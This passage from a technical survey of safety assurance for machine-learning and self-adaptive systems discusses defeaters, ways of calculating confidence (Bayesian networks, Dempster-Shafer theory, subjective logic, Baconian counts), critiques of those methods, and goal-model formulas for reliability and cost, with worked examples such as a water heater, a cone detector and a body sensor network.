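*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) offers a more systematic way to look for weak points in arguments about learned components. It uses assurance claim points, which Hawkins and colleagues introduced in 2011. An assurance claim point marks part of a safety argument's diagram and links it to a separate confidence argument, which explains why readers should trust that part. The confidence argument has to show that there are grounds for believing the part, that the remaining uncertainties have been identified, and that they are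 too small to cause concern.

Separating doubts from the main argument keeps it short enough to follow. Assurance 2.0 instead attaches doubts to the main argument, and its software can hide or show them.

The markers can go on the stated context, the evidence, or the inference from evidence to claim. Burton and Herd use the example of a neural network that recognises pedestrians. One of its safeguards detects images unlike those in the training data, and it has a weakness in each of these three places.

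The context is weak because nobody has a complete description of what a pedestrian can look like, so nobody can say exactly which inputs count as unfamiliar. One repair is to simplify the task so that the network has to detect all obstacles, human or not. The evidence is weak because unfamiliar inputs are rare, which makes it hard to measure how well the safeguard catches them. Engineers can run dedicated tests with synthetic or altered images, although Burton and Herd warn elsewhere that such images may not match real streets. The inference is weak because unfamiliar inputs may not cause most of the dangerous errors. Engineers can run targeted experiments to test whether such inputs lead to errors and how often they occur in use.

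More test data of the same kind would not fix any of these weaknesses. It would narrow the statistical uncertainty around the measured error rate, but leave open whether the test images represent the street or whether the engineers measured the right property. Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing argument may be possible if either the environment and task or the system itself is well understood. If neither is, they consider such an argument inconceivable with the methods of 2023. A neural network that keeps changing while it operates on a busy street would seem to meet neither condition. Their conclusion is a judgement based on conceptual analysis, without experiments.

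### One claim, two defeaters

Suppose the delivery robot's safety case contains the claim "the detector finds pedestrians well enough". (The numbers in this example are invented.) Nobody can test "well enough", so the engineers define it. In 999 out of 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian in the robot's path, the detector must report the person while they are still at least 3 metres away, and it must not do much worse for any recognisable group of people. As evidence, the engineers test the detector on recorded encounters, and it reaches the required rate.

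A reviewer raises an undercutting defeater by pointing out that the test recordings come from the same streets as the training data, so the detector may be relying on familiar backgrounds. The claim is now unsupported. The engineers record new encounters on streets the detector has never seen, and the detection rate stays the same. A detector that relied on familiar backgrounds would probably have done worse, so the result favours the claim over the doubt. The reviewer agrees that the defeater is refuted.

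Another reviewer raises the rebutting defeater that the detector misses people carrying something large, such as a mattress. The detector missed 4 of the 40 such people in the recordings, which sustains the defeater. Retraining would take months and might make the detector worse at something else, so the engineers work out the consequences of accepting the flaw.

People carrying large objects account for one encounter in 2,000. If the detector misses one in ten of them, that is one miss in 20,000 encounters, or 100 a year for a fleet with 2 million encounters. The robot moves at walking pace and most people step aside, so perhaps one miss in 50 ends in a collision. Forty people is a small sample, and the true miss rate could easily be twice as high. The doubt "the detector may miss people carrying large objects" then becomes a statement of residual risk:

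> Each year the fleet will probably hit about two people who are carrying large objects, and possibly four or more. The likely injury is a bruise, but a fall could be serious.

The assessor can accept or refuse this statement, but could hardly have done so with the original doubt. Suppose the assessor accepts it on condition that the robots count the people-sized obstacles that an ultrasonic sensor detects and the detector doesn't report. The engineers expect about eight a month. If the count exceeds 20 in any month, the robots slow down and the defeater reopens. The count has to come from a separate sensor because the detector can't record the people it misses. The acceptance should also lapse if the managing system switches to another detector configuration, since the engineers measured the miss rate only for this one.

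*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the rationale, assumptions and severity of every defeater, especially when someone dismisses it. In this example, one assumption is that mattresses are rare. If the robots start delivering near a furniture shop, a later reviewer can see from the record that the calculation no longer holds.

### Does answering a doubt raise confidence?

After the test on unfamiliar streets, should the assessor be more confident in the detector than before anyone raised the doubt, or only as confident?

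In Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's approach, eliminative argumentation, engineers build the case by listing reasons why the system might be unsafe, called defeaters, and refuting them. Confidence is the number of defeaters resolved out of the number identified, so it grows with each refutation. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the approach doesn't define how much it grows. The score is also easy to manipulate, because an author can add trivial defeaters and refute them. *Defeater Cards* likewise warns against "confidence-inflating" defeaters.

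Under the logical rules of Assurance 2.0, by contrast, a refuted defeater leaves the argument as if nobody had raised it. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby supported both views, saying that confidence should reflect the number and severity of the defeaters dealt with, and also that confidence in a claim stays the same once its doubts are resolved. They later proposed judging the search for defeaters like a hazard analysis, by its method and diligence rather than by how many it finds. Barrett and colleagues leave the question open.

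Much of the disagreement seems to depend on what the assessor believed beforehand. An assessor who had already lowered their confidence in the detector to allow for possible unchecked weaknesses should become more confident when a serious one is ruled out. An assessor who had never thought of the problem loses confidence on hearing of it and regains that confidence once the problem is ruled out. The refutation may also add new evidence for the claim itself, as the recordings from unfamiliar streets did. A defeater that nobody found plausible should not change anyone's confidence.

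### Do deductive arguments suit an open environment?

The other dispute is over whether the steps of an argument must be deductive. *CoDefeater* (2024), which is mainly about finding defeaters with language models, describes assurance arguments as typically inductive. Burton and Herd go further, saying that assuring machine learning requires an inductive approach. Nobody knows exactly how often each situation will occur on a real street, so any failure rate measured in tests is an approximation that rests on assumptions. On this view, anyone who makes a deductive argument about a street robot is claiming more certainty than they have.

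Bloomfield and Rushby concede the objection's point that nobody can know whether a list of hazards is complete, so an argument over hazards shows only that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". They reply that deductive form is meant to gather this uncertainty into the side claims and the evidence, where reviewers can find it, rather than remove it. For example, a side claim that the hazard list is complete might rest on evidence that a competent team used an accepted method diligently.

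That reply is convincing as advice on how to write an argument, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Evidence of diligence makes completeness more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so the inductive step remains, one level further down. How much this matters depends on the type of adaptation. For the water heater's ten fixed controllers, engineers can check many of the conditions the side claim must cover. If a controller keeps changing, the side claim must also cover future versions, and nearly all the support for it is inductive.

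## Calculating confidence in a claim

A sound argument can still rest on claims that are each slightly doubtful, and an assessor may want to know how much of that doubt reaches the top. Suppose an argument depends on ten claims, all of which must be true, and the assessor is 99% confident in each. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten claims are true is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. If nobody knows how the errors are related, the best guarantee is 0.90. That is the worst case, in which no two claims are ever false together and the ten doubts of 0.01 add up to 0.10. (In the best case the claims are only ever false all at once, and the answer is 0.99.)

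Multiplying the confidences and adding the doubts give nearly the same answer here because the doubts are small, but the answers diverge as the doubts grow. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues estimated their confidence in three subclaims about taking a dangerous AI model offline: 48% for detecting a new attack, 81% for revising the safety case and 56% for removing the model in time. Multiplying these gives about 22% confidence, while adding the doubts leaves none. To reach 95% confidence in a fragment of the case with seven components, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each.

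Multiplication is also wrong for some arguments, because subclaims can support a conclusion in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a step with three subclaims, held with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Confidence in the conclusion is 0.55 if the doubts are summed, 0.61 if all three subclaims must hold and their errors are independent, and 0.997 if each subclaim independently removes doubts about the same conclusion. Choosing the wrong rule can therefore cause a larger error than poorly estimating any one input.

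### Four methods on one argument

The assurance case for the water heater with an independent cut-off needs two claims: that the cut-off works, and that nothing the managing system does can impair it. Suppose the cut-off has passed all 18 of its tests and has kept working in all 8 trials in which engineers made the managing system misbehave. A real heater would need far more evidence, but small numbers keep the arithmetic short. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record. That gives 19/20 = 0.95 for the first claim and 9/10 = 0.90 for the second, or 0.855 for both together if their errors are independent.

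Four methods for calculating confidence take different inputs and give different kinds of answer:

| Method | Inputs | Combination rule | Result for both claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Probabilities of each claim, given its causes | Add up the probabilities of all cases in which both hold | 0.869 |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | Belief 0.9 and 0.8, the rest uncommitted | Multiply beliefs; multiply plausibilities | Belief 0.72, plausibility 1 |
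| Subjective logic | The same, plus base rates of 0.5 | Multiply, then share out some of the uncertainty | Belief 0.807, uncertainty 0.193 |
| Baconian count | Doubts raised and resolved | Add the counts | 5 of 7 |

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain statements, with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each statement. Its main advantage is that it can represent dependence. Suppose both heater claims rely on the same specification, which has a 0.9 chance of being right. If it is right, the claims have probabilities 0.98 and 0.95, and if it is wrong, 0.68 and 0.45. Each claim on its own still comes to 0.95 or 0.90, but the probability of both is

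0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.68 × 0.45 = 0.869.

This is higher than 0.855 because the claims tend to be true or false together. Engineers can also reason backwards through the network. If they learn that the managing system can impair the cut-off after all, the specification becomes more doubtful, and the probability that the cut-off works drops from 0.95 to about 0.82. The drawback is that somebody has to supply many probabilities. A yes-or-no statement with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows. Software also can't extract the dependencies from the assurance argument, which doesn't contain them, so a person has to work them out.

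Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave part of their belief uncommitted. A blurry camera image might justify some belief that a traffic light is red and some that it is "red or yellow", without dividing the second amount between the two colours. For each claim, the assessor assigns some belief to it being true and some to it being false, and leaves the rest uncommitted. Plausibility is one minus the belief that the claim is false. The assessor of the heater commits 0.9 to the first claim and 0.8 to the second, so belief that both are true is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The assessor commits nothing against either claim, so the plausibility that both are true is 1.

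When two sources bear on the same claim, Dempster's rule combines them differently. If the sources have beliefs *b*₁ and *b*₂ that the claim is true, *d*₁ and *d*₂ that it is false, and uncommitted amounts *u*₁ and *u*₂, the combined belief is

(*b*₁*b*₂ + *b*₁*u*₂ + *u*₁*b*₂) / (1 − *b*₁*d*₂ − *d*₁*b*₂).

The denominator removes the part on which the sources contradict each other and rescales the rest. This is convenient when the conflict is minor, but in a safety argument the contradiction may be the most important finding. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules.

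Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, uses the same three amounts and connects them to ordinary statistics. If *r* observations support a claim and *s* count against it, then

- belief is *b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*);
- disbelief is *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*);
- uncertainty is *u* = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*).

Belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u* add up to 1. *W* is the weight of the starting assumption, usually 2 for a yes-or-no claim. With a larger *W*, uncertainty falls more slowly as observations come in. The base rate *a* is the probability that the assessor would give the claim without any evidence, often 0.5. Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution over the possible values of a probability, with parameters *α* = *r* + *aW* and *β* = *s* + (1 − *a*)*W*, where *r* and *s* are the amounts of evidence for and against the claim. The mean of the distribution is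 *b* + *au*, and the distribution becomes narrower as observations accumulate.

For the heater, 18 passes and no failures give belief 0.9 and uncertainty 0.1, with a mean of 0.95. Eight passes give 0.8 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.90. With base rates of 0.5, the rule for "both claims hold" multiplies the beliefs and adds a third of the cross terms:

0.9 × 0.8 + (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) / 3 = 0.807.

The remaining 0.193 is uncertainty. The combined base rate is 0.25, so the mean is 0.807 + 0.25 × 0.193 = 0.855. Simple multiplication gives the same mean but doesn't show that nearly a fifth of the opinion has no evidence behind it.

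Baconian counts, the measure used in eliminative argumentation, don't use probability. If the engineers have resolved all four doubts they raised about the cut-off and one of the three they raised about interference, the count for the whole argument is 5 of 7. The count stays as two numbers rather than becoming a probability of 0.71, because 50 of 70 would give the same figure but describe a much more thorough search. If a reviewer thinks of three new doubts, the count falls to 5 of 10 although the heater is the same. That is reasonable, since the engineers now know of more that they haven't checked. The measure's weakness is that it counts every doubt equally. Either of the two open doubts might be trivial, or might be that the managing system can disable the cut-off.

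### A detector for traffic cones

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply subjective logic to a learned component that finds traffic cones, part of a driving function for motorway construction sites. In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With *W* = 2, the three numbers are

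- belief 2,334 / 2,442 ≈ 0.956;
- disbelief 106 / 2,442 ≈ 0.043;
- uncertainty 2 / 2,442 ≈ 0.001.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues attach this opinion to the claim about the detector's performance, but first they add uncertainty by hand. The reason they give is that people may not know enough about the quality of the test data. (They later update the opinion with results from a simulator while the function runs.)

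The third number depends only on the number of observations, so it would be 0.001 for any 2,440 cones, whether the photographs came from a hundred construction sites or from one sunny afternoon. It measures how much the sample size limits what the assessor knows, but not how well the sample represents conditions on the road. If most of the cones came from a few scenes, even the sample size would be misleading, since 50 cones in one picture are hardly 50 independent observations.

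The adjustment can easily outweigh the data. Suppose an assessor raises the uncertainty to 0.2 and shrinks the other two numbers in proportion. Belief falls to about 0.77. By the formula, an uncertainty of 0.2 corresponds to only eight observations, so the assessor is giving 2,440 cones the weight of eight. That may be sensible if the test pictures are unlike real roads, but the assessor has no mathematical basis for choosing 0.2 rather than 0.05 or 0.5.

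The 0.956 is essentially the share of test cones that the detector found. It is a good estimate of the chance that the detector will find the next cone, if that cone is like the ones in the test. But a safety case usually needs something else, such as confidence that the detector finds at least 95% of cones, and the heater example also left this out. The Beta distribution can provide that confidence. On the test data alone, it is over 0.999 that the true rate is above 94%, about 0.93 that it is above 95%, and only about 0.18 that it is above 96%. Barrett and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms. A developer can make a strong claim with less confidence or a weaker claim with more, which a single belief of 0.956 does not show.

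### Rerunning the published examples

Whether calculated confidence values deserve trust can partly be tested empirically. Graydon and Holloway (2016), working at NASA, examined 12 methods from 15 papers in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five methods used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related approaches such as Jøsang's opinions, and one used weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each method's published example, then changed the example to see whether the answer remained plausible.

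Graydon and Holloway reproduced ten examples, several only in part. Cyra and Górski's papers omitted the functions that convert verbal ratings into numbers, so Graydon and Holloway needed access to the software. Denney, Pai and Habli's paper omitted the weights, which Graydon and Holloway recovered by trial and error. The paper by Duan and colleagues used an early version of Jøsang's equations and contained a wrong value, as its authors confirmed. Nair and colleagues' instruction for turning the result into words would have produced "medium" every time. The other two papers, by Guo and by Guiochet and colleagues, had no worked example that anyone could rerun.

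Graydon and Holloway then found implausible results for nine of the 12 methods. The most common fault, found in six methods, was that good evidence for one claim masked missing or contrary evidence for another. They extended a Dempster-Shafer example by Ayoub and colleagues to 21 hazards. With good evidence for every hazard, the calculated support for the top claim was 0.801. When they supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, making the proof worthless, support fell only to 0.765. In another variant, operating history showed one hazard occurring far more often than the argument allowed, and support was still 0.777. All three arguments were acceptable by the method's own standard.

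Some confidence scores depended on how engineers had divided up the hazards. Yamamoto's method scores claims from −2 to 2 and averages them. A system with ten hazards scored 1.85 when nine were fully dealt with and the responsible engineer thought the tenth probably was not. When Graydon and Holloway described those nine as a single hazard, the system scored 1.25 on the same evidence. They report a much larger effect for the method of Ayoub and colleagues, a fall from 0.765 to 0.079, but this seems to be an error. The second figure results from dividing by 21 when only three hazards remain. The method's formula gives 0.555, so regrouping the hazards still lowers the score, but by much less.

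Other methods gave doubt too little or too much weight. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% in a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues, confidence in safety fell from 90.0% to 86.4%. With Cyra and Górski's method, when an assessor was certain or very confident about 17 of 20 hazards and only confident about the other three, the result was "very low" confidence in the system.

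The papers offered little evidence of their own. Cyra and Górski had asked 31 master's students to judge short arguments on a verbal scale. The students' judgements differed from the method's results by roughly one step on the scale, about as much as repeated judgements by the same student differed from each other. That is encouraging, but they had tuned the method on the same data. Nair and colleagues had surveyed 21 experts after a presentation, and 13 agreed that their method would make assessments more accurate. Nobody had shown that a higher score went with fewer accidents.

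Graydon and Holloway found no plausible justification for relying on any of these methods to decide whether a critical system should operate. They advised researchers to test whether different people applying a method to the same argument get similar results, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. They also recommended trying extreme cases on any new method and investigating every failed test, regardless of the calculated confidence. They acknowledge that their counterexamples don't show that a method is usually wrong, and they don't dispute the underlying probability theory. But the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to rely on the number, and most of the papers had offered only a single example with a plausible answer.

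### Replies to the critique

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples come from calculating confidence before reviewers have judged the argument sound. In Assurance 2.0, the worthless proof in the 21-hazard example would leave a claim unsupported, and the assessment would stop there. This works well against hidden counterevidence, but it depends on the reviewers. If they miss the bad proof and rate its claim as highly as the rest, the calculation won't reveal the mistake.

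Their method also multiplies the result of each step by the confidence in that step's side claim. In Zhao's example, 90% confidence that the engineers have dealt with the listed hazards becomes 76.5% if the assessor is 85% sure that the list is complete, and 89.9% if the assessor is 99.9% sure. These results are much more believable than those of the original network.

The reply about dividing up hazards is weaker. Bloomfield and Rushby call the counterexample contrived because ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one. That is true of test campaigns, but a narrow hazard is usually easier to deal with than a broad one, so splitting a hazard should not lower confidence in each part. A better answer, already in their formula, is to weight each hazard by its share of the risk. Ten parts of a hazard then carry the same total weight as the whole, and the result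 doesn't change. This requires knowing the shares of risk beforehand.

A weighted average is suitable for estimating confidence that the system will cope with the next hazard that arises, but not confidence that the engineers have dealt with every hazard. For ten equally important hazards, each dealt with at 99% confidence, the first figure is 0.99 and the second is about 0.90. Assessors could easily mistake one for the other, since both are confidence figures for what looks like the same claim.

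A more modest defence is that the numbers are useful only for comparison. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a presentation about a toolset for Assurance 2.0, rules out using calculated doubt for the overall decision. Assessors use it instead to track the weak and strong parts of an argument, and to compare arguments for systems that need different levels of assurance. Some errors matter less in comparisons. If an assessor is equally overconfident about every claim, the figures will all be too high, but the weakest claim will often still score lowest. The comparison fails, though, if the scores depend on how engineers divided the argument, as Yamamoto's do.

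Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to find out which ones matter. Bloomfield and Rushby built a Bayesian network for testing a program against its specification, using probabilities they admit they "plucked from the air". With the probabilities they print, an incorrect program passes its tests about 14% of the time. If engineers test only when reviewers are confident that the specification is testable, this falls to about 8%, mainly because a testable specification leads to a better test oracle. (Bloomfield and Rushby report 33% and 13%, but the 33% can't come from their printed table, which gives an incorrect program at most a 30% chance of passing.) With either pair of figures, the oracle deserves more attention, and an engineer can act on that without believing any of the percentages.

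Researchers have also designed new combination rules, or operators. Graydon and Holloway showed that Duan's method merges a strong proof and an equally strong failed test into equal belief and disbelief. Adding one weak code inspection then shifts the result in the software's favour. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues handle contrary evidence separately, using an operator called the refuting challenger. When an observation contradicts a claim, the operator moves belief to disbelief and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. This fits safety practice better than averaging, because a failed test should prompt an investigation even if a hundred others passed.

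These replies deal with many of the implausible results and make the numbers more useful for finding weak spots, but they don't supply the evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby show that their method gives sensible answers on the known counterexamples, and Herd, Heinemann and colleagues show that theirs responds sensibly in a few simulated scenes. Neither paper tests whether independent assessors would arrive at the same figure or whether the figure predicts accidents.

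### From confidence to risk

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence figure would not say how much harm to expect. For that, an assessor also needs to know what happens if the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

*R* = *P* × *R*(true) + (1 − *P*) × *R*(false),

where *P* is confidence in the argument, *R*(true) is the risk if the argument is correct and *R*(false) is the risk if it isn't. The worst-case calculation by Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright is a special case, in which a false claim means that the system fails every time.

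Suppose 100,000 water heaters are in use, and we have confidence 0.855 in the claim that the cut-off protects the user. If the claim is true, one person a year gets scalded. (These figures are also invented.) If it is false, the number of people scalded depends on how often the controller overheats the water, since a missing cut-off harms nobody until that happens.

| Confidence in the claim | Scalds a year if true | Scalds a year if false | Average |
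|---|---|---|---|
| 0.855 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.855 | 1 | 100 | 15.4 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 100 | 2.0 |

The first two rows have the same confidence, but their risks differ by a factor of 13. The last row has the highest confidence, but its heaters injure more people on average than those in the first row. An assessor who ranked the three rows by confidence would put them in the wrong order of risk.

The average can mislead too. All the heaters share one design, so either nearly all of them are protected or nearly all of them aren't. A confidence of 0.855 therefore doesn't mean that 14.5% of them have a bad cut-off. In the middle row, the owners face either one scald a year or a hundred, never the average of about 15. Someone deciding whether to sell the heater might reasonably refuse a 14.5% chance of a hundred scalds a year, even if they would accept a steady 15.

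The calculation has to pair the frequency of each type of failure with its severity. Graydon and Holloway demonstrate this with a Bayesian network from SERENE, a European project of the 1990s, which represented failure frequency and severity separately. They invented two systems with the same four frequencies and the same four severities. In one, the most frequent failure is the mildest, and in the other it is the most severe. Multiplying each frequency by its own severity and adding the results gives an expected harm of about 1 for the first system and about 1,000,000 for the second. The network rated them as equally safe because it did not link each frequency to its severity.

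In a self-adaptive system, the risk can change while the confidence stays the same. The managing system of this heater may install any controller, because the safety argument relies on the cut-off alone. If it replaces a steady controller with one that often overheats the water, the heaters move from the first row of the table to the second. The evidence about the cut-off hasn't changed, so confidence in the claim is still 0.855.

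## Goal models turned into formulas for reliability and cost

To track how well the current configuration works, engineers need a calculation that takes the configuration as an input. The confidence figure for the water heater was calculated without it. A goal model is a natural starting point because it already lists a system's tasks and the goals they serve. If engineers know how reliable each task is and how much energy it uses, they can calculate the reliability and energy use of the whole system, and repeat the calculation whenever something changes.

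An ordinary goal model has no place for uncertainty, though, and researchers have tried several ways of adding it.

### Goals that a system can partly meet

Requirements usually state what a system "shall" do, without exceptions. *RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2010) offers a vocabulary for stating exceptions. An engineer first identifies the requirements that the system must always satisfy, including safety requirements, and leaves them unchanged. The engineer may relax the others with phrases such as "as early as possible" or "as many as possible". In one example, a smart home helps a woman keep to her diet, partly through a fridge that reads food package labels. The relaxed requirement is that the fridge detects as many packages as possible. The engineer also records which sensors can observe the packages and how missing some would affect other requirements. In this case, the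 diet plan becomes less accurate, but the house can respond faster in an emergency.

RELAX defines these phrases in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. If the fridge detects 8 of 10 packages, the requirement holds to a degree a little below 1. The degree measures how close this result comes to being good enough. It isn't a probability, because the fridge has certainly missed two packages.

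*Fuzzy Goals for Requirements-driven Adaptation* (Baresi, Pasquale and Spoletini, 2010) builds the same idea into the goal model. Its example laundry system should keep the number of dirty clothes below five. In ordinary logic, 6 dirty clothes violate that goal as much as 60 do. In the fuzzy version, the degree of satisfaction falls as the number rises, so the system can balance the number of dirty clothes against the energy another wash would use. Engineers also have to choose how to combine degrees. Two goals satisfied to degrees 0.9 and 0.8 are jointly satisfied to degree 0.8 if the engineers take the minimum, and 0.72 if they multiply.

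Degrees like these help a system choose between imperfect options, but they don't measure risk. A system whose requirement holds to degree 0.8 could cause one injury a year or a thousand.

### Planning for wrong assumptions

Another approach is to attach the assumptions behind a design choice to the goal model. *Towards Requirements Aware Systems* (Welsh, Sawyer and Bencomo, 2011) does this and calls the assumptions "claims", though they are not claims in an assurance case. Its example is GridStix, a network of river sensors for flood warnings. The sensors can communicate by Bluetooth, which saves energy, or by Wi-Fi, which has a longer range and so makes it less likely that one failed sensor will cut off its neighbours. The designers chose Wi-Fi for times when a flood is near because they assumed that water and debris would then destroy enough sensors to break up the network. The running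 system monitors this assumption and, if the evidence goes against it, re-evaluates the options in its goal model and may switch to Bluetooth.

In a simulator, the network typically lasted about 5% longer with this mechanism than with fixed assumptions. Welsh and colleagues call the improvement small and leave open whether it justifies the extra complexity.

For assumptions that are hard to check before deployment, *Understanding the Scope of Uncertainty in Dynamically Adaptive Systems* (Welsh and Sawyer, 2010) proposes testing how the system would behave if they were false. Such tests can be expensive, so the paper reserves them for the least certain assumptions and those whose failure would do the most damage. Such an assumption is much like a defeater that the engineers think may one day be sustained and have prepared for.

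### The gap between required and estimated satisfaction

*Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles* (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, 2013) calculates how often a system will miss a goal, which fuzzy degrees and marked assumptions do not show. The calculation uses the probabilities of obstacles, which are conditions that can prevent the system from achieving the goal. The paper's example is an ambulance service that has to reach the scene within 14 minutes in 95% of cases. The goal model allows 1 minute to allocate an ambulance, 2 minutes to mobilise it and 11 minutes to drive there.

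An ambulance on its way may get lost, get stuck in traffic or break down. Suppose 20% of ambulances go to unfamiliar areas, the satellite navigation fails in 10%, and 95% of the crews with both problems get lost. The probability of getting lost is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019. Suppose also that 2% of ambulances get stuck and 0.5% break down, and that 99% of the lost ones, 98% of the stuck ones and all the broken-down ones arrive late. The probability that an ambulance takes longer than 11 minutes is

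1 − (1 − 0.019 × 0.99)(1 − 0.02 × 0.98)(1 − 0.005) = 0.0429,

so the service achieves the driving goal with probability 0.957. Allocation succeeds in time with probability 0.98 and mobilisation with probability 0.989. (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde print 0.984 for mobilisation, but their own inputs give 0.989, and so do their later results.) All three steps have to succeed, which gives

0.98 × 0.989 × 0.957 = 0.928.

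The service must reach 95%, so it falls short by 2.2 percentage points. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde call this gap the severity of the violation and use it to decide which obstacles to deal with first. With only one of the three driving obstacles present, the service would still reach 95%, but any two together would bring it below that. The worst pair is getting lost and getting stuck, at 93.2%.

A less frequent obstacle can do more damage than a more frequent one. In a model of a carpooling service with 63 basic obstacles, the driver gets lost in 6% of cases and stuck in traffic in 10%, but getting lost does more harm to the top goal because it can disrupt both the pickup and the drop-off. With all the obstacles included, the service would fulfil about 28% of ride requests, against a requirement of 95%. This estimate assumes no countermeasures and uses probabilities from the personal experience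 of the researchers and their colleagues.

The gap measures how often the system misses a goal, which is only part of residual risk as ISO/IEC defines it. An ambulance that arrives a minute late counts the same as one that never arrives. The multiplication also requires the steps to be statistically independent. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde argue that subgoals are independent if none is redundant and none contradicts another, but this shows only that they are logically independent. A snowstorm could still delay the crew's departure and the drive on the same day.

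### From a goal model to a formula

The ambulance calculation describes a system design with fixed probabilities. In *Taming Uncertainty in the Assurance Process of Self-Adaptive Systems*, Solano, Caldas and colleagues (2019) wanted a calculation that a managing system could repeat during operation. They extended GODA, an earlier tool for analysing dependability from goal models, and tried the extended version on a body sensor network. Sensors on a patient's body measure blood oxygen, heart rate, temperature and blood pressure. A central hub combines the readings, classifies the patient's risk as low, medium or high, and raises an alarm in an emergency.

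Engineers start by drawing the goal model and adding symbols for whatever they don't know yet. Each task at the bottom of the model gets three:

- *r*, its reliability, which is the probability that it succeeds when it runs;
- *f*, its frequency, which is the share of the time that it runs;
- *w*, its cost, here the power it uses.

The branch for each sensor consists of three tasks: read the data, filter out noise and transfer the result. Each branch also has a context variable *c*, which is 1 if the sensor is available and 0 if it isn't. A marker on the parent task, "monitor vital signs", means that any combination of available branches can fulfil it. Five branches give 31 combinations with at least one sensor, and with the marker the engineers don't have to draw them all. The fifth branch is a placeholder, X, for a sensor that nobody has specified yet.

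The tool then builds a small Markov decision process for each task, which consists of states, probabilities of moving between them, and points where something other than chance determines the next move. A task starts running with probability *c* × *f* and otherwise gets skipped. Once running, it succeeds with probability *r* and otherwise fails, so its overall probability of success is *cfr*. A model checker called PARAM does this calculation symbolically, so it outputs a formula rather than a number.

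Formulas for larger parts of the goal model follow from how the branches relate. If two branches have success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and context variables *c*₁ and *c*₂, the reliability of their parent is:

| Relation between the branches | Reliability of the parent |
|---|---|
| AND: both must succeed | *c*₁*p*₁ × *c*₂*p*₂ |
| OR: at least one must succeed | *c*₁*p*₁ + *c*₂*p*₂ − *c*₁*p*₁*c*₂*p*₂ |
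| Context-dependent choice: at least one available branch must succeed | The same as for OR |

Context variables are required in the formula for a context-dependent choice but optional in the formula for an OR. The formula for a placeholder has an extra factor that is 1 if the missing part becomes available at run time and 0 otherwise.

The tool builds a formula for the whole system by starting at the top goal and replacing each goal with the formula for its subgoals until only tasks remain. The model checker analyses only one small model at a time. A single model of the entire system could have too many states to analyse.

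Suppose the oxygen and heart sensors are both available, and each of their six tasks always runs and has reliability 0.99. One branch succeeds with probability 0.99³ = 0.9703. The probability that at least one of the two succeeds is

0.9703 + 0.9703 − 0.9703² = 0.9991.

If the oxygen sensor switches off to recharge, its context variable becomes 0 and the result drops to 0.9703, with no need to rebuild the model.

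The formula also accounts for how often each task runs. If the three tasks in a branch each ran only 90% of the time, it would give (0.9 × 0.99)³ = 0.707 for that branch. Skipped readings lower this "reliability" as failed ones do, so the managing system can raise it by taking readings more often, which uses more power.

### What the formulas leave out

The figure of 0.9991 holds only if the two branches fail independently. Suppose they share one radio, which works 99% of the time, and the other four tasks are independent. Each branch still has a reliability of 0.9703, but the probability that at least one succeeds is now 0.99 × (1 − 0.0199²) = 0.9896. Both readings fail about 12 times as often as the original formula predicts. Engineers can represent the radio as a separate task that both branches need, but only if they notice that the branches share it.

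A high result may also fail to show that a particular patient is adequately monitored. The goal model counts vital signs as monitored if any branch works. With all four known sensors available and the same task reliabilities, the probability that at least one branch succeeds is above 0.999999, while the probability that all four succeed is about 0.89. For a cardiac patient, a working thermometer is a poor substitute for a heart sensor, so a safety case for that patient would need a claim about the heart branch in particular.

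The cost formula needs similar care. For two available branches, Solano and colleagues print

(*w*₁ + *w*₂) × *p* − *w*₂*p*₁,

where *p* is the probability that at least one branch succeeds. If each branch in the example costs *w*, this comes to about 1.03*w*. That would suit a spare sensor that starts only after the first has failed, but two sensors that both keep running use 2*w*. Anyone reusing the formula should check which case applies.

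### Choosing an adaptation while the system runs

Before deployment, engineers write an adaptation policy by hand. In the body sensor network, the policy set targets of 90% reliability, plus or minus 2 percentage points, and 0.47 watts of power use, plus or minus 0.01. It let the managing system change how often the sensors take readings and how often the hub processes them.

During operation, the managing system measures the reliability, frequency and cost of each task and checks which sensors are available. It puts these values into the formulas and compares the results with the targets. If either result is too far off, the managing system uses the formulas to test the permitted changes, looks for a combination that meets both targets, and applies it to the sensors and the hub.

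This is fast enough for a small system. The cost formula had 60 parameters, took up 22 kilobytes and took about 0.020 seconds to evaluate on an ordinary processor. But the search is exhaustive, so the number of combinations matters more than the time for each. Four sensors and the hub, with four possible settings each, would give 1,024 combinations, which would take about 20 seconds to evaluate one after another. Formulas also grow quickly as engineers add branches to the goal model, and Solano and colleagues describe the method as efficient only for "a reasonable number of parameters".

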